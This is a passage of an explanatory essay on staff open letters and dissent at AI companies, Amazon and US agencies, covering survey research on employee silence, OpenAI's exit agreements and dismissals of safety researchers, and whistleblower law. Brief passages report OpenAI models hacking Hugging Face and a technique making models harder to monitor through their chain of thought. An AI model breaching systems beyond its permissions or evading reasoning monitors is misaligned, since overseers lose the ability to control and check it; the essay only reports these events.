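Whether a letter can help with that depends on what the companies would do if their rivals slowed down. If each would gladly slow down too, they have an assurance problem, and learning that the others are willing might be enough. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued in his comment on the letter that coordination becomes possible once people at the various labs, in both China and the United States, see that the others agree. But if each company would rather keep racing while the others slow down, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios put it. Knowing that the others have good intentions doesn't solve that, because each company still gains by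 cheating. They would then need a way to check on each other and penalize cheating, which is roughly what the signers asked the government to help build.

### Was the wording too mild?

Mowshowitz called the letter "masterfully worded". He praised it for asking only for preparations, using "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop", and not spelling out the danger to human survival. People could therefore sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was necessary yet. He believed a blunter text would have lost many signatures, including important ones.

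Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns advanced AI could cause human extinction, went through the same text clause by clause. He was glad it existed and liked its frankness about automated AI research, but thought most of it was too soft. The signers began by saying that AI could bring a dramatically better future, but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares compared them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, and who begin their joint statement by saying the bridge could improve people's commutes.

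Soares objected most carefully to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected the public would take it to mean present problems, such as models breaking out of test environments, while many signers meant future AI that could escape human control and wipe people out. He also thought that mentioning security and oversight made the problem sound manageable by ordinary means. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control."

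Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better and that people should be willing to sign it. He also admitted that the phrase about emerging risks was deliberately ambiguous. They disagreed mainly about whether a clearer warning would have been worth fewer signatures.

Some signers' comments show that people with different views could accept the letter's wording. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "conflicted" because he distrusted governments with such powerful technology. Micah Carroll of OpenAI went further, writing that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

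All four count equally toward the total. A politician who reads that 1,300 employees signed can conclude that at least that many want the government to prepare, but she can't tell how many would support using the tools next year. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left a comment, and people with unusual or strong opinions were probably more likely to leave one.

The organizers could have kept the mild text and asked each signer one more question, such as whether they would support slowing down now, within two years, or only after a serious accident. Publishing the totals for each answer would have given Soares much of the clarity he wanted without losing Mowshowitz any signatures. Journalists could also have reported how many signers wanted an immediate slowdown, which might be why some of the companies' communications teams would have resisted the idea.

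### The people who did not sign

Nobody at these companies seems to have explained publicly why they refused to sign *Pacing the Frontier*. The contrast with OpenAI in 2023 makes sense, since more than 90% of staff at each of these companies hadn't signed and anyone who disagreed could ignore the letter.

A missing signature was also poor evidence of disagreement. OpenAI endorsed the letter and Altman said publicly that the pace of development would need to be controlled, but his name wasn't on the list of signatories on the first day.

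The best clues to what objectors thought come from people who signed with reservations and from outside critics. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and warned against slowing down while competitors advanced. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. Drago and Moore signed anyway because they thought good planning could deal with these problems. Someone with the same worries and less faith in planning could reasonably have declined to sign.

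An employee might also have agreed with the letter but thought it would have no effect. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as at OpenAI in 2023, but that this one was meant to change the policy of a government hostile to international control. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful to policymakers, because officials who know they lack expertise can point to a credible public signal when they act.

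### Amazon, the NIH and the EPA

In three letters from 2025, staff were criticizing the people they worked for, and two of those letters came from government agencies.

The Amazon letter had over 1,000 signatures but did not name the signers. Paoli reports that they ranged from cashiers at Whole Foods, the supermarket chain that Amazon owns, to IT support technicians. They wanted Amazon to power all its data centers with renewable energy, give employees a say in how it uses AI, and not allow its AI to be used for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. Amazon called the claim that it had abandoned its climate commitments "categorically false".

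The month before, Amazon had announced about 14,000 job cuts among its 350,000 office staff, and Reuters had reported that the total could reach 30,000. Employees who signed by name might have worried that their managers would remember it during the next round. Complete anonymity removed that worry, but it also kept colleagues from finding each other through the letter, and outsiders couldn't see whether any signers had built the AI systems it criticized. Even with anonymity, only about 0.07% of Amazon's 1.53 million employees signed.

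In June 2025, staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, published the Bethesda Declaration to protest the termination of 2,100 research grants. They accused the agency's leaders of wasting public money and harming people's health. Woodward and Ellgren (2025), in *Hundreds of NIH scientists pen letter criticizing Trump's deep cuts*, counted 92 staff who signed by name and another 250 who supported the declaration anonymously. Anonymous supporters made up 73% of the total, three times the share on *Pacing the Frontier*.

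The signers described a "culture of fear and suppression" in the civil service. Jenna Norton, one of the main organizers, had recently worn a mask at a senator's forum to hide her identity, but she signed the declaration under her own name. "I am so scared about doing this," she told the Associated Press, adding that she couldn't have lived with herself otherwise. Sarah Kobrin, a branch chief with 21 years at the NIH, said she signed because she did not want to be "a collaborator" in political interference with science.

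Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, said that the signers had misunderstood some of his policies but that "respectful dissent in science is productive". In April he had promised staff that they could speak freely without retaliation. He had also organized a famous letter of dissent against COVID-19 lockdowns in 2020, and the NIH staff modeled theirs on it. Punishing them would have looked hypocritical, and they presumably knew that. Nearly three-quarters of the supporters still withheld their names.

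Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published their own letter of dissent that summer, and the agency put about 140 of the signers on leave. An employer can do this only to people it can identify, which suggested that the NIH staff who withheld their names had been sensible. Those who had signed by name in June could now see what their own director might have done, and anyone at a third agency who was asked to sign a letter that autumn would have had good reason to ask for anonymity or refuse.

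### What anonymity appears to change

The share of anonymous signatures was highest where staff had the most obvious reason to fear their employer, and lowest where two employers supported the letter.

| Letter | Signatures when counted | Anonymous share | Management's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | Over 1,000 | 100% | Rejected its criticism on climate |
| NIH, 2025 | 342 | 73% | Disputed it but said dissent was welcome |
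| "We Will Not Be Divided" | Over 450 | About 50% | Altman backed the limits, then made a deal |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,134 | 24% | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

This pattern fits the idea that people hide their names when signing is risky. But the Amazon figure is weak evidence for it, because the published list named no signers and so can't show how many would have been willing to be named.

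Google allows a slightly fairer comparison, since its staff signed both of the 2026 letters. If almost 400 of the 450 early signers in February worked there, and half of all signers were anonymous, then between about 43% and 57% of the Google signers must have been anonymous. In July, 35% of them were. So Google's staff hid their names more often when they were urging their own company to turn down the Pentagon than when they were asking the government for help. However, the two letters had different signers and addressed different issues. Someone might sign a letter about weapons anonymously because she fears strangers on the internet more than her manager.

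It is also hard to say how many extra signatures anonymity brings in. At most, it nearly quadrupled the Bethesda Declaration's total, from 92 to 342, and raised the total for *Pacing the Frontier* by 31%. The real gains were smaller, because some anonymous signers would surely have signed by name if that had been the only way to sign.

The option to sign anonymously may help people who don't want to sign more than those who do. Suppose OpenAI's 2023 letter had offered it, and a quarter of the 747 signers had used it. The list of names would have omitted about 187 signers and the 23 employees who hadn't signed. Anyone who noticed that a colleague's name was missing would have had to assume he had probably signed, since 89% of the missing people had. A holdout could also have told an insistent teammate that he had signed anonymously, and nobody could have checked. This works only when turnout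 is high. At Anthropic in 2026, almost everyone missing from the list hadn't signed, but there were so many of them that nobody stood out.

Anonymous signatures weaken a threat to resign, as does publishing only a verified total, because a board facing 700 anonymous resignations can't tell whether its best researchers are among them.

Comparing letters can't establish how large any of these effects are, because the Amazon, NIH and AI company letters differed in what they demanded, what signers stood to lose, how organizers recruited people and when the signatures were counted. An organizer could learn much more by varying one thing within a single letter. She could randomly assign staff to two forms, one that publishes signers' names unless they tick a box and one that withholds their names unless they tick a box. If many more people signed the second form, fear of being seen had kept supporters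 away. If fewer did, some people had signed the first form mainly so that others would see their names.

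## Surveys and interviews on why staff stay silent

To learn whose reaction worries people who stay silent, researchers have usually asked employees directly. Comparing two sign-up forms would show only how many people hold back when others can see their names. Nearly all of these studies of employees are about speaking up to managers, and very few are about disagreeing with colleagues.

### What employees keep from their managers

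In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) proposed a theory of why whole workforces keep quiet about problems. They thought the silence started with senior managers who dislike criticism, especially from below, and who assume that employees are self-interested and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers rarely ask for feedback and react badly when they get it. Employees talk to each other about this and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and managers may then take their silence for agreement.

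Employees can also overestimate the risk of speaking up. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken imagine someone who voices dissent and soon misses a promotion. Colleagues assume the dissent was the reason, and the story spreads whether or not it is true. So a survey can find widespread fear of retaliation at a company that seldom retaliates.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. They asked whether people felt comfortable raising problems with their bosses, whether they had ever felt unable to, and what they thought would have happened if they had spoken up. About half generally felt comfortable, and 34 of the 40 had kept quiet about something important at least once. The most common subject they kept quiet about was a boss's or colleague's poor performance, which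 15 people mentioned. Eight mentioned an ethical or fairness issue.

The table shows what people feared or believed would happen if they spoke up. Many gave more than one reason.

| Reason for silence | People out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 12 |
| It would damage a relationship | 11 |
| It would make no difference | 10 |
| They would lose their job or a promotion, or suffer some other punishment | 9 |
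| It would upset or harm someone else | 8 |

Only three more people gave the top reason than cited fear of punishment, so the ranking could easily change in another sample. Still, many of these employees worried about something milder than losing their jobs. One said that once people call you difficult to work with, it is very hard to get any work done. Milliken and colleagues argued that a bad label makes people lose the trust and cooperation they need to do their jobs, which hurts their careers even if no manager decides to punish them.

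Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were uneasy about raising it too. A "yes" counted only if the person gave some evidence, such as what coworkers had said in private. Pluralistic ignorance therefore doesn't explain most of these cases, at least among close colleagues. An assurance problem fits better, because people knew that others agreed with them and still said nothing.

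Milliken and colleagues thought the figure of 34 out of 40 might be too low because American MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak up. It could also be too high, since students with a story about keeping quiet may have been keener to volunteer.

Some silence doesn't feel like fear at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the unspoken rules that people follow about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large corporation. According to HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, more than 230 employees of the high-tech multinational took part, and they had held back ideas for improving the work as well as bad news. Detert and Edmondson then used surveys to check whether people elsewhere believed in the same rules, and developed questions to measure five of them:

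- Assume that the boss feels some ownership of whatever you are criticizing.
- Don't speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in public.
- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

These beliefs helped predict who stayed silent even after the researchers accounted for other known influences. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the researchers' explanation that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place."

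An open letter to a company's board breaks at least two of these rules, since it bypasses managers and embarrasses them in public. An engineer might agree with the whole letter and still feel that signing it would be improper. She could then truthfully answer no if a survey asked whether she feared retaliation.

A supportive team leader may not be enough for employees to speak up. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño interviewed 89 people in manufacturing and research units of a high-tech multinational. They found that leaders at many levels, from supervisors to senior managers, affected whether employees thought they could speak up.

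### Software engineers with ethical concerns

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on, what they did, and what made it easier or harder to act. They got 115 responses in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were about military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). People with a concern were more likely to answer, so the study can't show how common such concerns are.

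Many engineers did something short of open protest. One who had to build a way around spam filters deliberately built it badly. Others asked for a different project, turned down job offers or quit. A machine learning researcher worried that a system for identifying faces would be used for surveillance. He persuaded his managers to build one that only checks whether two photos show the same person, partly by arguing that the team was too short-staffed for the original plan. But managers who hear mostly about staffing won't learn how strongly their engineers object.

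Open confrontation had mixed results. An engineer working on hospital software refused to rush out an update that might harm patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management backed down and reassessed the update. Another engineer warned that rounding off map coordinates would wrongly deny some people insurance. His client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

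Worries about money, visas and bad references held people back. One interviewee said that Indian engineers on H-1B visas who lose a job have so little time to find another that they take whatever is available. People found it easier to act if they had savings, had no dependents or had parents who could help them. If this is also true at AI companies, the employees who speak up may be those who could most easily cope with losing their jobs, rather than those who are most worried about the issue.

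Widder and colleagues disputed Belfield's description of AI researchers as an organized community with a shared culture. None of their participants who worked on AI described themselves that way, and the only interviewee who mentioned trying to organize a union had tried alone. But only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a big technology company at the time, while Belfield's examples came mostly from such companies. Engineers at small firms may have the same worries but nobody to discuss them with.

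A larger survey covered 421 developers in 2024. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. The 74% presumably includes some who would object first, some who would keep quiet, and some who see nothing wrong with such tools. The researchers, from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, noted that refusing could limit a developer's career.

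### Staff at AI companies

There is much less evidence about employees of the leading AI companies. In *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns, describes interviews with current and former staff. Many didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it, and another expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination."

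That answer resembles what the MBA students told Milliken and colleagues, which makes it more believable. But AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who trust their employer have less reason to talk to a whistleblowing group. AIWI has also worked with Coventry University to design a survey of staff at the leading AI companies, and has promised a report. It says it won't compare or rank companies. That should make people more willing to answer honestly, since their answers can't help or hurt their employer, but the report also won't show which companies' staff are most afraid.

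Companies' written policies are easier to study than employees' reasons for staying silent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy in November 2025. Anthropic had described its policy in a survey response and planned to share more, but had not published it. OpenAI says that its policy bans retaliation and that staff have been able to report concerns anonymously through a 24-hour "Integrity Line" since April 2024. A month later, OpenAI was criticized for requiring departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their equity, which probably affected how some employees judged the hotline. OpenAI later dropped the requirement.

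About a third of American workers fear negative consequences if they report misconduct, according to a survey of more than 1,000 people described in Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026). Outten & Golden, the law firm that commissioned the survey, has an interest in the subject. Nobody has published a comparable percentage for AI companies, so it isn't known whether their staff are more afraid than other workers.

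*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves when outside reviewers question them, particularly if everyone is rewarded when the company releases a model or rises in value. An engineer who reports a problem that delays a release could then cost her whole team money. Even with an excellent manager, she might dread telling her colleagues what she had done.

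### Fear of colleagues

Fear of managers and fear of colleagues can have opposite effects on whether someone signs a letter. Suppose two engineers report in a survey that they don't feel free to say what they think. One supports a letter against the chief executive but is afraid of her director, so she doesn't sign. The other opposes the letter but is afraid of his teammates, so he signs. Their survey answers would be the same, although fear removed one signature and added another. When executives support a letter, as they did at OpenAI in 2023, both fears push people to sign.

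Most of the studies above can't separate concerns about bosses from concerns about peers. Milliken and colleagues asked only about speaking to people higher up, and their category for damaged relationships includes both bosses and peers. Some interviewees clearly had peers in mind, including one who was less worried about promotion than about becoming "an outcast in the family".

A few of Widder and colleagues' participants also talked about their coworkers. One avoided discussing ethics because they didn't want to judge coworkers or be judged by them, and thought such talk could make the workplace hostile. Another felt like an outcast as the only person in the office with a concern. Some found it harder to object to a boss they liked, and one remote worker said that a weaker bond with his manager made it easier to push back. But coworkers also helped. One employee used the company directory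 to find people with similar worries and started reading and discussion groups with them.

The best data on fear of disapproval come from research on political opinions. In the 1970s, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet to avoid isolation. This makes their side look even smaller, so more of them keep quiet, which she called a spiral of silence. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between thinking that others agree with you and being willing to speak. The correlation was no weaker online than offline.

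Suppose half of a company's staff think most colleagues agree with them, the other half think most disagree, and half of all staff speak up. With a correlation of 0.10, 55% of those who think most colleagues agree would speak up, compared with 45% of the others. The largest correlation in the analysis was 0.34, for people talking with family, friends or neighbors about issues that affected them directly. At that level, the figures would be 67% and 33%.

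A dispute at work probably has more in common with the second case, because it affects everyone directly and people have to keep seeing each other. That is a guess, since the figure covers family, friends and neighbors, not colleagues. The correlation also doesn't show that feeling outnumbered made people quiet. Outspoken people may attract friends who agree with them, and then overestimate how many other people agree.

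Repeated surveys can test whether people who see opinion changing also change how willing they are to speak. Matthes did this in *Observing the “spiral” in the spiral of silence*, surveying the same people three times about unemployment. His results supported the spiral of silence theory.

However, these studies measured whether people would give their own opinion, not whether they would sign a statement written by someone else. Someone who feels outnumbered in a political conversation can change the subject, but a missing signature stands out once nearly everyone has signed, so the pressure that normally keeps people quiet might make them sign.

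Researchers could separate fear of managers from fear of colleagues by varying who would find out about an objection. They could describe the same objection to every employee and randomly split them into four equal groups, telling one that nobody would learn who had raised it, another that only their manager would, a third that only their teammates would, and the last that both would. If 70% said they would object if nobody would know, 60% if only their manager would and 35% if only their teammates would, colleagues would be the bigger deterrent. Employees may not act as they say they would, but the survey would at least distinguish the two fears.

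### Matching private opinions to signatures

People asked afterwards why they signed may have forgotten how unsure they were, or may prefer a flattering explanation, just as Asch's participants underestimated how often they had gone along with the group. Former employees are easier to interview than current ones, who still have a job to protect. But those who left may have been unhappier than those who stayed, and may remember the campaign differently because of how they left.

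An anonymous poll before and after a campaign would avoid much of this, especially if researchers could compare the answers with the share of each team that signed. Staff wrote the OpenAI letter and most of them signed it within about a day, far too quickly for anyone to organize a poll first. A company would therefore need an outside pollster who already surveyed staff every few months about things like trust in the chief executive, the board and the safety process. Within days of a letter, the pollster would ask the same questions again, along with some new ones:

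- Do you agree with the letter?
- Given how things stand, do you want its demand met?
- What share of your team do you think agrees with it?
- Did you sign, and did anyone ask you to?
- Whose reaction worried you, if anyone's?

The first two questions need to be separate because some people, like Sutskever, want a letter to succeed without believing all of it. The third would measure pluralistic ignorance. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) uses a similar method in a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States. Students mark both their own view and what they think is their field's view on a list of statements, including some about working for companies that harm the environment.

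Suppose everyone on a team of 20 answers honestly, and 12 want the demand met. If 19 signed, at least seven signed without wanting it. If only five signed, at least seven supporters held back. The poll before the campaign would help show whether people had changed their minds. If support rose from 60% to 90% while 95% signed, most signers would really agree with the demand, though their agreement might be recent. If support stayed at 60% while 95% signed, at least 35% of the staff signed without wanting the demand met, and assurance couldn't explain their signatures.

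Comparing teams would also help estimate how often opponents sign, even if people wouldn't admit to signing a letter they opposed. If the signing rates of supporters (a) and opponents (b) are each the same in every team, then by the earlier formula, plotting each team's signing rate against its share of supporters gives a straight line. Suppose 90% sign in teams where half support the letter, and 98% sign in teams where 90% do. Extending the line to a team with no supporters gives b = 80%, and extending it to a team with only supporters gives a = 100%.

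Opponents probably feel more pressure in teams with more supporters, so b would be higher there. The straight line would then underestimate how often opponents sign. Researchers could check this by comparing teams with similar levels of support where managers or teammates had approached different numbers of people.

Staff would need good reason to believe the poll was anonymous. The pollster could let people choose a private code to link their answers over time, keep team-level results outside the company, and combine the results of any team of fewer than about ten people with those of another team. Without these safeguards, the results could help managers find their critics and organizers find holdouts. Boudreau and colleagues' method from Bangladesh, which randomly records some "no" answers as "yes", would further protect answers to the most sensitive questions.

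Management might still refuse to allow it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that involved asking its employees whether they would support internal whistleblowing channels. Management would probably object even more to a poll on whether employees supported the chief executive.

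## What happened to staff who raised safety concerns

Nobody has published a poll like that from OpenAI, so the main evidence on how dissenters fared there after November 2023 comes from individual cases. Many safety researchers resigned during 2024, and the company fired others that year and in 2026. These departures all attracted press attention, but anyone who stopped raising concerns and kept their job is missing from this record.

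### Two dismissals in April 2024

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on safety and was an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov worked on reasoning but had also spent time on the safety team. Altman had rejoined the board the month before, after a board-led investigation cleared him.

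Aschenbrenner told Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. He said he had removed what he thought was sensitive before sending it to three outside researchers for feedback, and that colleagues did this all the time. When he asked which part was confidential, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it had fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of his security memo to board members.

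OpenAI told The New York Times that July that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Nobody disputes that he sent a document outside the company, but there is disagreement about whether OpenAI would have fired someone else for the same thing. To settle that, outsiders would need to know how many of his colleagues had shared similar documents and what happened to those who had. Izmailov doesn't seem to have given a public account.

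### Resignations and exit agreements

Sutskever and Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised their team 20% of its computing power, but Leike complained that they had struggled to get what they needed. He joined Anthropic, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved there that summer. Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the few months before August, according to Fortune (2024).

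People leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to explain why. The company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and they weren't allowed to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who didn't sign within 60 days would lose the company equity they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the sales that were their only chance to turn their equity into cash, so even those who kept it had to worry about annoying the company.

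Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Because of the secrecy clause, he had no easy way to find out whether anyone else had refused. Even if 20 people had each been willing to refuse as long as the other 19 did, none of them could have safely asked the others.

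The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, with similar provisions. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company.

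Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the threat was harmless, because the company never has to carry out the threat if everyone who cares about the money signs and keeps quiet.

### "A Right to Warn"

The letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" came out on June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI backed down on its exit agreements. Six of the letter's 13 signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. By comparison, 18% of the OpenAI staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, with the company's approval, did so anonymously.

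The signers argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account. Confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so, as the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much either, because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the signers weren't illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

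- Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other benefits.
- Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- Support "a culture of open criticism", in which staff can raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising a concern have failed.

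The last principle is the most demanding for a company, because an employee would decide for herself whether the other channels had failed, and competitors could read whatever she published. The signers argued that companies could avoid such disclosures by building channels that worked.

Platformer complained that the signers had accused the company of recklessness without offering many details. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence about OpenAI's safety, since readers couldn't check a general accusation. But it does less to weaken the signers' demand, which was for permission to give details. Kokotajlo did give The New York Times one specific example, saying Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without first getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed it.

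The well-known AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Their support made it harder to dismiss the 13 signatories as a disgruntled fringe, but it couldn't show how many other staff agreed.

### The firings of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI told the Journal that the three had mishandled sensitive information, "breaking the trust essential to our work."

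Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI had let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the hack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which tests whether AI systems could escape human control. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

The three published a joint letter and separate posts on October 8. The table shows what each said OpenAI had told them, and how they answered.

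| Employee | Reason given, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups, which implied a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from what he sent, and kept his managers informed |
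| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique that supposedly made OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. Safety researchers check models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep that reasoning readable, and the three said the leak had undermined this work. They had also heard a rumor about a shared board-level memo, which they said nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

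OpenAI rejected their account the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted the company as saying it fired them for a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

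The two sides may partly be describing the same conduct. If Korbak told METR something that OpenAI considered off limits, the company could call it mishandling information and he could call it doing his job. But they contradict each other about the rules, since OpenAI says its policies were "clear" and the three say that staff were still working out the policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Someone with access to the company's files could check this by comparing the date of the written policy with the dates of Korbak's messages.

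OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, which policies they broke or which outside organization was involved. METR declined to comment. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the firings to METR or the hack. Korbak said nobody had put the reasons in writing. Employers often keep quiet about dismissals to protect people's privacy or avoid a lawsuit, so OpenAI's silence doesn't show that it has nothing to reveal. But Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three with specific concerns, which it could have done privately.

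The timing is also odd, because OpenAI fired three people in the same week for what seem to be different things. They took this as a sign that the stated reasons were pretexts. The company may instead have been searching its records for the source of the September article and found unrelated violations. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company looking for a leaker has to decide whose messages to read first.

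### Why no second staff letter appeared

Wang urged her former colleagues to "take a stand now against this kind of maneuver". The joint letter also urged them to keep holding the company to its mission, and closed with the staff's 2023 slogan. No staff petition, mass signing or walkout in support of the three seems to have become public in October or November. Employees may have protested privately, and Forlini described continuing controversy among them.

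OpenAI's statement about the three was about as vague as the board's explanation for firing Altman in 2023, but staff didn't respond with a letter like that year's. So an unexplained dismissal isn't enough to prompt a mass signing, even at the same company.

In 2023 OpenAI's leadership team wanted Altman back, while in 2026 it had fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang itself. Losing Altman threatened the company's value and the share sale, but losing three researchers did not. Microsoft had also offered everyone a job in 2023. By 2026 OpenAI employed thousands more people, and most employees had probably never met the three. An engineer could reasonably wonder whether one of the researchers had leaked something and wait for more facts, which never came out.

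OpenAI also made a protest letter harder to write by saying it "strongly" agreed with what the three had recommended. They had asked it to bring outside safety auditors into the company, as Altman had promised in September, to keep its models monitorable, and to keep supporting open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. Employees who wanted those things could no longer demand that management agree to them. They could still have asked for the three to be reinstated or for an independent review of the evidence, but those demands were riskier for employees who didn't know what the evidence was.

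The positions in the dispute had barely changed by October 23, when EconoTimes published *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The three researchers had worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in mid-November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. It is too early to tell whether this amounts to the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised.

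### What the law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States, unionized or not, when they act together over their working conditions (legally, "concerted activity"). For example, an employer can't lawfully fire staff for circulating a petition about layoffs. The act excludes supervisors, managers, independent contractors and government employees, so it would not have protected Mira Murati when she signed the 2023 letter. It also usually doesn't protect employees who complain only on their own behalf.

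Staff letters on AI often have only a weak connection to working conditions. A complaint about exit agreements that put pay at risk is clearly connected to them. A letter asking a company not to sell AI to the military may not be, unless the signers can show how the contract affects their own work. The same might be true of a safety researcher's warning that a model could harm the public.

Even employees the act covers may wait years for a remedy, which is usually reinstatement and back pay. A fired engineer on an H-1B visa generally has 60 days to find another employer or leave the country, so she could win her case long after moving home.

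California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some people at companies developing the most advanced AI when they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

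But SB 53 covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. An engineer who maintains databases and sees falsified safety results may not qualify. A reported danger must also involve a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Reports of violations of the law itself don't have to meet that threshold.

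Korbak and Balesni probably had the right kind of job to qualify for protection under SB 53. But METR is not a government body, and by their own account the three were doing ordinary work with outside experts, not reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The law is therefore a poor fit for their case, unless they had also raised such a danger inside the company.

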